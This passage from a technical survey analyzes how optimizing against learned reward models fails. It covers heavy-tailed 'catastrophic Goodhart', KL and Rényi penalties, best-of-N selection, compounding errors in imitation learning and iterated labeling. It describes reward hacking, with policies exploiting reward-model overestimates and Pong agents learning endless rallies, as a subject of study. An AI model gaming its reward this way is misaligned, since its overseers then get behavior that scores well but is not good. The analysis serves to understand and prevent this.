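A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's scores have no upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study scores whose distribution under π_ref is *heavy-tailed*. This means that the probability of a score above x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function:

e^{tx} · P(score > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

They prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M and any κ > 0, some policy has an average score above M and a KL divergence from π_ref below κ.

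The proof uses a policy that gives slightly more probability to outputs with extreme scores. Suppose P(score > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1 under the starting model, and the new policy raises the probability of scores above t to 10/t.

| t | Probability above t, π_ref | Probability above t, new policy | Contribution to average score | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^−9 | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
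| 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

More extreme outputs make the same contribution with a smaller KL divergence. If P(score > x) fell as e^{−x} instead, the KL divergence would stay near 10 in both rows.

If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero gets about the same true reward as π_ref. Its score can therefore be enormous without any real improvement, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". No finite β prevents this, because the penalized objective has no maximum.

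The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would increase both the score and the KL divergence. Bounding the scores rules out the failure the theorem describes, but rare outputs can still cause smaller errors, as in the bounded examples above.

#### When errors are light-tailed

A KL penalty works much better if the error X = R̂ − R is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. The formula for the optimized policy multiplies the probability of each output by

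e^{βR̂} = e^{βR} · e^{βX}

When R and X are independent under π_ref, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of R. If both factors also have finite averages, optimizing R̂ gives the same average true reward as optimizing R at the same β. Kwa and colleagues prove a related theorem that if the true reward has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Independence is a strong assumption, and errors that average zero for each value of the true reward are not enough. In one example from the paper, the true reward R has a standard normal distribution. The error X is normal noise with mean zero and variance 4 when R is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores come almost entirely from noise on mediocre outputs. As we select for higher scores, the average true reward approaches 1, because outputs near R = 1 need slightly less noise to reach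 a high score. The paper incorrectly gives this limit as 0. With either limit, the average stays bounded even though much better outputs exist.

#### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from the chat model Llama 7B. The scores looked light-tailed in every case except Starling on random tokens, where the evidence was ambiguous.

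Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts. But the chat model would almost never write it. Producing it 1 percent of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

These tests suggest that catastrophic Goodhart was not a major risk for the two models. However, the tests measured scores, not errors, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of true reward in practice, and suggest that dependence between the two explains why optimization still reduced true reward in earlier experiments.

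#### Rényi penalties

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the *Rényi divergence*

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_{π_ref}[ (π/π_ref)^α ]

A higher order α gives more weight to large density ratios. As α approaches 1, the divergence approaches KL. At α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), so limiting it is equivalent to limiting χ². As α goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio. For the policy that makes a one-in-a-million output appear 10 percent of the time, the divergence is 1.06 in the KL limit, 9.2 at α = 2 and 11.5 in the infinite limit.

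Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence with α > 1 keeps the average score finite if P(|score| ≥ x) is at most 2·exp(−(x/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. This condition covers heavy-tailed scores when θ < 1, but not power-law tails such as 1/x³. Scores with a 1/x³ tail still have a finite mean square, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound shows that a χ² limit keeps the average score finite.

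In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with searches for high-scoring token sequences, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the learned reward closer to a more trusted "gold" reward than KL penalties did. However, the theoretical guarantee concerns only the learned score, which can be finite and still wrong.

### The penalty that training code computes

Training code usually estimates KL divergence by averaging log(π/π_ref) over sampled responses. Developers often clip each logarithm to between −τ and τ so that rare extreme values don't destabilize training. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyzes the resulting errors.

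With n prompts and K responses per prompt, they show that the error from sampling is at most

(1 + 2τ/β) · [ √(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK)) ]

with probability at least 1 − δ, for a fixed policy and rewards between 0 and 1. For n = 1,000, K = 4, β = 20 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.11 with τ = 5 and 0.21 with τ = 20. A low threshold reduces sampling noise, but it also changes the objective, and more samples do not correct this.

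Clipping the logarithm weakens the penalty on rare outputs further. In the one-in-a-million example, the logarithm for the rare output is 11.5. Clipping it to 5 reduces the policy's KL penalty from 1.06 to about 0.4. The penalty would be the same for a one-in-a-trillion output, so it no longer depends on how rare the output was.

Tang and colleagues bound the error from the reward model using Cauchy–Schwarz as before, so their result contains χ² divergence even though the training penalty is KL. They also bound the multiplier in that result, √(1 + χ²), by the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in responses. If these factors are 2 and 100, the error could be up to 200 times as large as on the training data.

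### Low penalized regret is not low true regret

KL-regularized training has strong guarantees if we count the penalty as part of the objective. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) shows that regret on the penalized objective can fall below ε with a number of samples of order

max(β²D², β/ε) · log 𝒩

where D measures how well π_ref covers the problem and 𝒩 is the effective number of candidate reward functions. The method collects its samples in two stages. A lower bound of order β·log 𝒩/ε shows that the dependence on ε cannot be improved when ε is small.

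Ordinary guarantees require a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², so cutting regret tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. Here it takes only ten times as much once ε is small enough, which is around 0.001 when β = 10 and D = 10.

The rate is faster because the penalized objective is smooth and flat near its maximum, so a small error in the reward model causes a loss proportional to the square of the error. The earlier bound by Dandapanthula and colleagues, which contains the variance of the error, has the same form.

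But the penalty itself can cause regret on the true reward, as shown earlier, even when the reward model is exactly right. Writing regret_β for the regret with the penalty included, we have

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ regret_β + KL(π* ‖ π_ref)/β

More data reduces regret_β but not the last term.

To guarantee a true regret below ε, the developer can increase β until the last term is below ε/2. If π_ref gives the best response with probability 0.01, KL(π* ‖ π_ref) is log(100), or 4.6, so β must be at least 9.2/ε. Both β²D² and β/ε then grow as 1/ε², so the advantage of the faster rate disappears.

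The faster rate is therefore useful if the developer values staying close to π_ref for its own sake, for instance to preserve varied responses. If the penalty is only meant to protect against errors in the reward model, the relevant quantity is still regret on the true reward.

### Best-of-N selection

A developer can also optimize without training a new policy. *Best-of-N* selection draws N responses from π_ref and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. It can return a response only if at least one of the N draws produced it, so

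π_N(y|x) ≤ P(at least one draw is y) ≤ N · π_ref(y|x)

No density ratio exceeds N, whatever the reward model's scores. The change of measure then gives

E_{π_N}[e] ≤ N · E_{π_ref}[e]

With N = 16, selection can make any type of bad response at most 16 times as common. This limit on the density ratio also keeps the KL divergence below log N, or 2.8 nats. But limiting a trained policy's KL divergence to 2.8 nats would allow much larger density ratios.

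In the model with rare bad outputs, best-of-N returns a bad output whenever at least one of the draws is bad:

| N | Share of bad outputs | Average error | Bound on average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.99996 | 1.5 | 15 |

The bound is nearly exact for small N, and it also shows why N cannot grow indefinitely. Yet N must be large enough for the draws to include a good response. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, capture both effects in a regret bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out logarithmic factors, it is

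J(π) − J(π_N) ≲ C_π/N + √N · err

for any comparison policy π, once N is somewhat larger than C_π. With C_π = 10 and err = 0.01, the two terms are equal at N = 100, where each is 0.1.

In general, best-of-N with the best choice of N has regret of order (C_π·err²)^{1/3}. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot guarantee a better dependence on err, even when C_π is small. They also prove that every selection method has regret of at least ¼·√(C_π·err²) on some problem, and that a better method can match this lower bound up to a constant factor. For C_π = 10 and err = 0.0001, ignoring constants, the regret is about 0.005 for best-of-N and 0.0003 for the better method.

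Best-of-N does achieve the better rate in err if the comparison policy's largest density ratio is small, not just its average ratio C_π. But the largest ratio can be exponentially larger than the average.

The better method, *InferenceTimePessimism*, uses sampled responses to approximate a policy with a χ² penalty. It calculates a threshold λ from the scores of N samples, then accepts a new response with probability proportional to β·(R̂ − λ), or never if the score is below λ. β now controls the optimization pressure, and N controls only computation.

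With β = 20 in the rare-bad-output model, this method returns a bad output about 11 percent of the time no matter how large N gets, whereas the rate for best-of-N approaches 100 percent as N grows. The developer still has to choose β, and the best value depends on the coverage and the reward error, which are both unknown.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using an existing reward model. As N increased, best-of-N accuracy first rose and then fell, although the selected answers' scores kept rising. With InferenceTimePessimism, accuracy did not decline in this way, and the scores stopped rising beyond a certain N.

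## What does imitation learning show about errors on unfamiliar states?

In *imitation learning*, a policy learns to copy an expert's demonstrations without a reward model. It can match the expert almost perfectly on the states the expert visits and still lose most of the available reward, because one mistake can lead to states that no demonstration covers. But this loss is easier to bound than the loss from optimizing a reward model, because imitation training doesn't push the policy toward its own errors.

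### Behavior cloning and the quadratic bound

*Behavior cloning* treats imitation as supervised learning. It trains a policy to predict the expert's action from each state in the expert's recorded episodes. The first step in training InstructGPT was behavior cloning, which fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by contractors.

Let π_E be the expert's policy, which need not be the best possible one. Let ε_h be the probability that the learned policy π̂ disagrees with the expert at step h of one of the expert's episodes. The cloning error is the average over steps:

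ε = (1/H) · Σ_h ε_h

New demonstrations give a good estimate of ε. But once the learner acts on its own, its earlier actions determine which states it reaches, so its inputs no longer follow the training distribution. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*.

Suppose the expert is deterministic and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the learner does exactly what the expert would have done, so it sees the states that the expert would have seen. The probability that the first mistake comes at step h is therefore at most ε_h. From then on the learner can lose at most 1 per step, or H − h + 1 in total. Adding up the possibilities gives

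J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ Σ_h ε_h · (H − h + 1) ≤ H · Σ_h ε_h = εH²

Ross and Bagnell established this quadratic dependence in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Many papers write T for the horizon and call the result the εT² bound.

A problem with two doors reaches the bound. The correct door leads to a room where every step pays 1, and the wrong door leads to a room with no reward and no exit. The learner picks the wrong door with probability εH but never makes a mistake in the good room. Its average error over the expert's H steps is ε, and its expected loss is εH · H = εH². With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, it always picks the wrong door and loses all 100 units of reward, although it agrees with the expert on 99 of the expert's 100 steps.

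The loss is smaller if the mistakes are spread evenly. A learner that errs with probability 0.01 at every step and earns nothing after its first mistake has an expected loss of

Σ_h (H − h + 1) · ε(1 − ε)^{h−1} ≈ 37 for H = 100

Over 10 steps, the same learner would lose 0.53, so making the episode ten times as long multiplies the loss by about 70. If each mistake added 1 to the loss and the learner then acted like the expert again, the loss over 100 steps would be 1.

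Mistakes also compound when a model predicts a sequence from its own earlier outputs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a formula by Kääriäinen for this effect. Suppose each output, 0 or 1, should repeat the previous one, and the learner flips it by mistake with probability 0.01. If we always supply the correct previous output, the learner makes one mistake per 100 outputs on average. If it reads its own outputs instead, a flip makes every later output wrong until another flip corrects it, and the formula gives an average of about 29 mistakes per 100 outputs.

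### Asking the expert about the learner's states

Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects training data on the states that the learner itself visits:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
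5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds the expert can control some steps, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that later policies will never visit.

The guarantee depends on two quantities. One is ε′, the learner's error rate on its own states. The other is u, the most return that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over right afterward. Imagine a policy that follows the learner for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Leaving the learner in control for one more step costs at most u times the probability that it disagrees with the expert at that step. Adding up all H steps gives

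J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ u · H · ε′

With u = 3, ε′ = 0.01 and H = 100, the loss is at most 3. The *recoverability* condition is that u stays small as episodes get longer, which means the expert could soon recover from any mistake. In the two-door problem, even the expert can't leave the wrong room, so u = H and the bound is again quadratic in H.

DAgger makes ε′ small by retraining on the data from all rounds so far. Over many rounds, its average error approaches ε_N, the error of the single policy that best fits the data from all rounds. Each round's error is measured on the states that round's policy visits, so a low average means that at least one policy has a low error on its own states. For strongly convex losses and unlimited data per round, Ross and colleagues prove that after on the order of uH rounds, up to logarithmic factors, one policy loses at most u · H · ε_N plus a constant. The bound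 is useful only if some policy in the class can match the expert on all the collected states, including those reached only after a mistake.

In one experiment, a linear controller learned from a human's demonstrations to steer a kart around a floating track. Training on more of the human's laps did not improve the cloned controller, because the laps were very similar and showed little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each.

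A second experiment used Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy never learned what to do right next to one and often got stuck there. DAgger's policies reached those positions during training and learned to get past the obstacles.

DAgger helped much less in a handwriting task where each predicted letter was only one of many inputs to the next prediction. Cloning got 83.6 percent of characters right and DAgger got 85.5 percent.

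### How many demonstrations does a long task need?

Cloning would not learn the policy in the two-door example, because one demonstration shows the right door and a learner that copies it never makes a mistake. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that cloning likewise loses nothing on Ross and Bagnell's example after a single expert episode. The quadratic bound limits the loss at a given error rate, but the amount of data imitation needs also depends on how fast the error rate falls as demonstrations are added.

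Rajaraman and colleagues study problems with S states in which the expert may follow a different rule at each step. With N demonstrations from a deterministic expert, cloning makes mistakes only in states that the demonstrations missed, so its error rate is of order S/N and its loss is at most of order SH²/N. They prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even one that can query the expert during N episodes of its own. In the worst-case problems, the learner sometimes reaches a state where it has no advice, and it can't recover if it guesses wrong. In such problems u is of order H, so the result is consistent with DAgger's better guarantee.

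Knowing the transition probabilities does help, because the learner can then choose actions in the missed states that bring its overall pattern of visits closer to the expert's. This reduces the loss to at most the smaller of SH^{3/2}/N and H√(S/N), up to a constant. For S = 100, H = 100 and N = 100,000, the order of magnitude falls from 10 to 1.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic dependence can disappear even when the transitions are unknown. They consider ρ, the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert anywhere in an episode, instead of counting mistakes at single steps. If R is the largest possible total reward, the loss is at most R · ρ, because the learner loses no reward in an episode without disagreement.

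The simplest case has a deterministic expert and a finite set Π of deterministic candidate policies that includes the expert's. A candidate that disagrees somewhere in a share ρ of episodes matches all N demonstrations with probability (1 − ρ)^N, which is at most e^{−ρN}. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that matches all the demonstrations has

ρ ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/N

For a million candidate policies, δ = 0.01 and N = 10,000, ρ is at most 0.0018. If an episode has H = 100 steps, each with a reward of up to 1, the loss is at most 0.18. The older analysis bounds the error per step by log(|Π|/δ)/N and then multiplies by H², which gives a bound of 18.

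Most neural-network policies assign probabilities to actions, so they rarely match a demonstration exactly. For such policies, Foster and colleagues analyze *log-loss* cloning, which chooses the policy that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. This is a common way to train language models. With a deterministic expert, the loss in reward is at most 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/N. This bound grows linearly with H if each step can give a reward of up to 1, but doesn't grow with H if the maximum total reward stays fixed.

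The result requires that log|Π| not grow with the horizon H, which is reasonable when one network chooses the actions at every step. If each step has a separate policy, log|Π| is proportional to H and the quadratic dependence returns, in agreement with Rajaraman and colleagues. DAgger can then improve on cloning if u is small. When the steps share parameters, Foster and colleagues prove that no method of querying the expert improves on the linear rate for all policy classes, even if mistakes are easy to recover from.

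Stochastic experts are harder to imitate, and the loss may then fall only as H√(log|Π|/N). In the numerical example above, with H = 100, reducing the loss to 1 would take on the order of 180,000 demonstrations, compared with 1,800 for a deterministic expert.

In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the loss, as a share of the available reward, did not grow with the length of the task. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that in partially observable tasks, where the expert can use information that the learner lacks, the loss grew strongly with task length for cloning and less strongly for DAgger. It suggests that *misspecification*, which means that the learner's policy class does not include the expert's policy, may be a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than too few demonstrations. Misspecification might also explain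 the kart experiment, since a linear controller probably could not reproduce a human's steering exactly.

### Small errors in continuous actions

The argument based on ρ requires the learner to match the expert's action exactly, which is possible for words or button presses but not for steering angles. A learner whose angle is always off by a thousandth of a degree disagrees with the expert at every step, so ρ = 1 and the bound gives no information.

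Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such small errors can grow exponentially. This happens even in *stable* systems, where the effects of a disturbance die out exponentially if no one reacts to it, and even if they also die out when the expert is in control. In the worst case, the learner's expected loss is at least of order

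min(1.05^H · ε_N, constant)

where ε_N is the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's states with N demonstrations. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for H = 100 and 17,000 for H = 200.

The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations do not distinguish. Each expert stabilizes its own system but would destabilize the other. For example, let x be a vehicle's distance from its path and u its steering, in two systems with opposite steering:

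| | Next distance | Expert's action | Result with this expert | Result with the other expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.5x + u | u = −x | −0.5x | 1.5x |
| System 2 | 0.5x − u | u = x | −0.5x | 1.5x |

If the learner copies the wrong expert, a deviation of 0.001 grows to about 1 after 17 steps. If the expert never leaves the path, the demonstrations contain only x = 0 and u = 0, so the learner can't tell from them which system is the real one. In this small example, the learner could avoid this growth by never steering. Simchowitz and colleagues rule out that solution by constructing problems in which doing nothing would match the demonstrations badly.

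This growth resembles the geometric amplification in value estimation, but here the deviation grows in the physical system instead of in an estimate. The theorem also covers offline reinforcement learning algorithms that know the reward. It applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state alone and whose randomness, if any, doesn't depend on the state. For systems that are unstable without control, the paper proves exponential growth for every kind of policy. These are worst-case results, though, and the simulated walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions but showed no growth in loss with the horizon.

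Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, point out that coverage in the usual sense is as good as possible here. The data come from the expert, so the expert's concentrability coefficient is 1. But the slightest deviation puts the learner in a state that never occurs in the data, so the learner's coefficient can be infinite.

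They analyze two remedies that don't require querying the expert repeatedly. *Noise injection* adds random disturbances to the expert's actions during the demonstrations, which gives the learner the examples it lacks of how the expert corrects small deviations. *Action chunking* has the policy choose several actions at once and carry them out without observing the state in between. If the system is stable without control, deviations shrink during this time, whereas an imperfect policy that reacts constantly could amplify them.

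*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a policy that chooses each action from an older state reduces compounding errors as much as action chunking does. The advantage of chunking therefore doesn't depend on making fewer decisions.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) examined how often real systems are stable enough for chunking. It measured how an error spreads from individual states, both when the policy continued its planned actions and when it replanned. Clearly stable states were uncommon, and errors often grew. The paper concludes that standard imitation learning doesn't reliably teach a policy to recover from errors, and recommends training on disturbed states.

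Cloning error can be a poor guide to performance when systems amplify errors by different amounts. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) studies robots in which a low-level controller moves the arm to the positions that the policy requests. Its bound on the probability of failure depends on the validation loss multiplied by the controller's amplification of errors. A controller setting that halves the loss but quadruples the amplification doubles this product, so choosing the setting with the lowest loss can be a mistake.

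### Drifting into errors and searching for them

In both cloning and reward learning, developers measure error on one distribution, but the policy's performance depends on error on another. A cloned policy drifts away from the data by accident, when it fails to predict the expert's action. Training on a reward model instead pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, including inputs that score highly only because the reward model overestimates them.

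This difference is already large with one decision. For H = 1, the quadratic bound limits a clone's loss to ε, with no condition on coverage. In the earlier model with rare bad outputs, the reference policy produces bad outputs 1 percent of the time. A clone that gives a different answer 1 percent of the time produces them at most 2 percent of the time. Optimizing against the reward model at β = 20 raised the share to 99.6 percent, although the reward model was wrong on only 1 percent of the data. Unlike the reward model's error, the cloning error directly limits how much the policy's behavior can change on the expert's inputs.

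The house robot that collected mistaken rewards in the shower shows the same difference over many steps. Its reward model had an expected error of 0.001, and over 100 steps the robot lost 89.1 of a possible 90. A robot that cloned a worker who stayed in the kitchen, with an error rate of 0.001, would make a mistake in at most 10 percent of episodes, so its expected loss would be at most 10, even if it could never recover. The first error is a gap in reward and the second is a rate of disagreement, but both look negligible on the data.

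Cloning also has a limitation, because these bounds compare the learner with the expert, not with the best policy. If a hospital's physicians achieve an average outcome of 0.7 and the best policy would achieve 0.9, a perfect clone of the physicians still has a regret of 0.2. To do better, the hospital needs information about which outcomes are good, but a policy that chooses actions using this information can also exploit errors in it.

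Expert data also make learning faster. In the earlier contextual-bandit bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues, regret falls as S/N when C* is 1, but only as about √(S/N) when C* is 2. With 100 prompts (S) and 10,000 examples (N), these bounds are on the order of 0.01 and 0.1. The rates differ because one example of an expert's choice is enough to learn the best action for a prompt. When the data also contain worse actions, the learner must compare noisy average rewards, whose errors shrink only as 1/√N.

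Long episodes again make learning harder. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, Rashidinejad and colleagues' lower bound for expert data is S/((1 − γ)²N), which is quadratic in the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ).

DAgger's counterpart in reward learning is to collect new labels on the optimized policy's outputs and retrain the reward model. In DAgger, the expert tells the learner what to do in an unfamiliar state, while a new reward label only corrects the score of an output the policy has already found. The next round of optimization can then find a different output that the reward model overestimates.

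## Does collecting new labels during optimization close the gap?

A developer who keeps collecting labels can check the optimized policy's outputs and correct the reward model where it was wrong. This removes the overestimates that optimization exploits, although it may take several rounds. It is much less useful for finding good responses that the policy never tries, and it can't correct the labelers' mistakes.

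### Optimize, label, retrain

*Iterated reward learning* repeats four steps:

1. Optimize a policy against the current reward model.
2. Sample responses from the new policy.
3. Ask people to compare or score those responses.
4. Add the labels to the dataset and retrain the reward model.

Like DAgger, it collects data where the learner goes. For a single decision, the earlier decomposition shows why this helps:

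regret ≤ E_{π*}[R − R̂] + E_{π̂}[R̂ − R]

Labels on the learned policy's responses measure the second term directly. In the model with rare bad outputs, 99.6 percent of the policy's output is bad at β = 20, so even ten labels would reveal the problem. Repairing the reward model takes more labels. Suppose again that there are 1,000 bad outputs, that they make up 1 percent of the reference policy's output, and that a label corrects only the output it belongs to. If the developer labels 1,000 samples from each new policy, the expected course is roughly this:

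| Labels so far | Bad outputs not yet labeled | Bad share of the newly optimized policy's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 369 | 98.8% |
| 2,000 | 25 | 85% |
| 3,000 | 0 | about 0% |

The policy hardly improves until the last round, because optimization shifts it toward whichever outputs the reward model still overestimates. But this also makes the remaining errors easy to find. In the third round, 25 outputs make up 85 percent of the samples. If all 3,000 labels had gone to outputs sampled from the reference policy, only about 30 would have fallen on bad outputs.

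Correcting a reward model with new labels takes more rounds when the model overrates some outputs more than others. Dandapanthula and colleagues simulated four bad outputs, each with a true reward of −1, that a judge scored at 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The optimized policy almost always gave the first one, so labeling the policy's output corrected that score but left the other three wrong. At β = 2, regret with the KL penalty included stayed above 3.4, compared with about 4 before the correction. A second round of labels would mostly have covered the output scored at 5.

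The first term of the decomposition is harder to reduce this way. If R̂ underrates good responses, optimization moves the policy away from them, so labels on its new output never reveal the mistake. If the reference policy often gives these responses, labeling its output would reveal the error, but if both policies rarely give them, neither source of labels helps.

#### Use in practice

Christiano and colleagues were already collecting comparisons throughout training in 2017. When they fitted the reward model only to comparisons gathered beforehand, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies. In later Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, agents persistently exploited the reward model only after labeling had stopped, which fits this pattern.

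For language models, Anthropic's *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2022) describes updating reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. Meta also used successive rounds of feedback and updates for Llama 2 in 2023. Dandapanthula and colleagues call this procedure the usual defense against reward hacking, in which a policy scores well by exploiting a flawed measure.

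Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward model overoptimisation in iterated RLHF*, studied repeated rounds of RLHF on a benchmark with simulated preferences. Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round, but so did the gains in performance. Restarting each round from the original policy was robust, though it limited how far optimization could go. Policies initialized in other ways often failed to recover from early overoptimization. More accurate rewards in later rounds therefore don't necessarily correct what the policy learned from an earlier reward model.

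### Reaching responses that the policy would not try

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A with a true reward of 0 and B with a true reward of 1, and the reference policy produces B once in a million times. With β = 20, training on the true reward would raise B's probability to 99.8 percent. But a developer who collects labels by comparing pairs of responses from the current policy can't label B until the policy produces it. After 100,000 comparisons, there is an 82 percent chance that B has never appeared, and until it does, the labels won't train the policy to produce it more often.

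Online DPO repeats the DPO calculation on a growing set of comparisons sampled from the current policy. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this *passive exploration* and prove that it can be extremely slow. For any β above about 11.5, there is a problem with only two responses where, with constant probability, every policy from the first ½·e^{β/8} rounds has a penalized regret of at least 1/8. That is about 134,000 rounds for β = 100 and 36 billion for β = 200.

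The proposed remedy is *optimism*, which means acting on the most favorable estimate of the rewards that is consistent with the data. The policy then either earns a high reward or produces responses whose labels correct the estimate. An optimistic reward model doesn't underrate the best policy, so the first term in the decomposition above is at most zero. The second term, the overestimates on the learned policy's own responses, remains, but new labels expose those errors. Pessimism removes the second term and leaves the first, so it suits a fixed dataset, where no new labels will arrive to correct an overestimate.

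Xie and colleagues implement optimism with one extra term in the DPO objective. In each round, their algorithm XPO compares one response from the current policy with one response ỹ from the reference policy. It then chooses the policy that minimizes

α · Σ_i log π(ỹ_i | x_i) + (DPO loss on all comparisons so far)

The first term is lower when the policy gives less probability to the reference policy's usual responses, so minimizing it moves probability to other responses unless the labels are evidence against them. In the example, ỹ is almost always A, so the bonus raises the probability of B, and the next comparisons show whether people prefer it.

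Drawing one response in each pair from the reference policy also matters. Xie and colleagues note that if both responses come from the current policy, the algorithm can fail to explore even when the reference policy covers the good responses well. A policy that nearly always gives the same answer mostly yields pairs in which both responses are the same.

After T rounds, the penalized regret of the best policy found is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

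(V_max + R_max) · e^{2R_max} · √( C_cov · log|Π| / T )

Here R_max is the range of rewards, V_max limits the reward differences a policy can imply, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies, which must include the optimal one. The *coverability* coefficient C_cov is the largest density ratio of any candidate policy to the best possible data distribution, which the developer doesn't need to know. In the two-response example, C_cov is at most 2, because data split evenly between A and B would cover every policy. The density ratio to the actual reference policy, however, can reach a million.

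Guarantees for passive methods depend on the larger number. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) analyzes offline, online and mixed data collection under a KL penalty, and Xie and colleagues place it in this group.

C_cov can be large, and it equals the number of possible texts if the candidate policies include one for every text. The bound is useful only when the candidates overlap heavily or are few. The objective is also non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to optimize as the KL penalty weakens, which is when exploration matters most. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched DPO variants that lack its exploration bonus while using much less preference data.

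### When greedy collection is enough

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* reaches a more favorable conclusion about collecting labels without a bonus. Each round of its procedure compares responses sampled from the current policy, refits the reward model to all the labels, and sets the new policy to π ∝ π_ref·exp(βR̂). Under the paper's conditions, the total regret over all rounds stays below a fixed limit, no matter how long training continues.

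The proof relies on the randomness that the KL penalty preserves. If all rewards lie between −B and B after removing each prompt's shift, the formula keeps every response's density ratio between e^{−2βB} and e^{2βB}. The policy can therefore still produce every response that the reference policy can, so every comparison has some chance of exposing a wrong reward function. The probability of choosing a wrong one falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite.

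The regret in this theorem counts only the response that the reward model ranks highest, not the random responses sampled for labeling. If we count the whole randomized policy and include the KL penalty, the best regret bound that the paper cites for greedy collection grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. That bound comes from *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*.

Like the paper's offline result, the theorem requires a compact class of candidate rewards that includes the true one, with each candidate's best response ahead of all others by a fixed margin. This margin condition is very restrictive. Suppose one candidate scores A above B by 1 and another scores B above A by 1. If a continuous path within the class connects them, the best response must change somewhere along it, and at that point the top two responses tie, which violates the condition. A connected class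 can therefore satisfy the condition only if all its members have the same best response to almost every prompt, which leaves nothing to learn about which response is best.

A neural network whose weights can take any values within fixed limits gives a connected class, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary reward models unless we restrict them to a set of well-separated candidates.

The paper defends the margin by arguing that people may not notice very small differences in reward. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal responses also loses little reward each time, but the total loss can be large. If the rewards differ by Δ, finding the better response takes on the order of 1/Δ² comparisons, and losing Δ in each one adds up to about 1/Δ. This total is 10 for Δ = 0.1 and 1,000 for Δ = 0.001, so no single limit on the total loss holds for all differences.

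Even when the conditions hold, the limit on the number of mistaken rounds can be very large. For pairwise comparisons with B = 1, the constants in the proof make it at least about 900·e^{8β}, which is almost 3 million at β = 1 and about 25 trillion at β = 3. The theorem is therefore compatible with the slow learning that Xie and colleagues prove. For a fixed problem and β, greedy collection eventually stops making mistakes, but the time it takes can grow exponentially with β.

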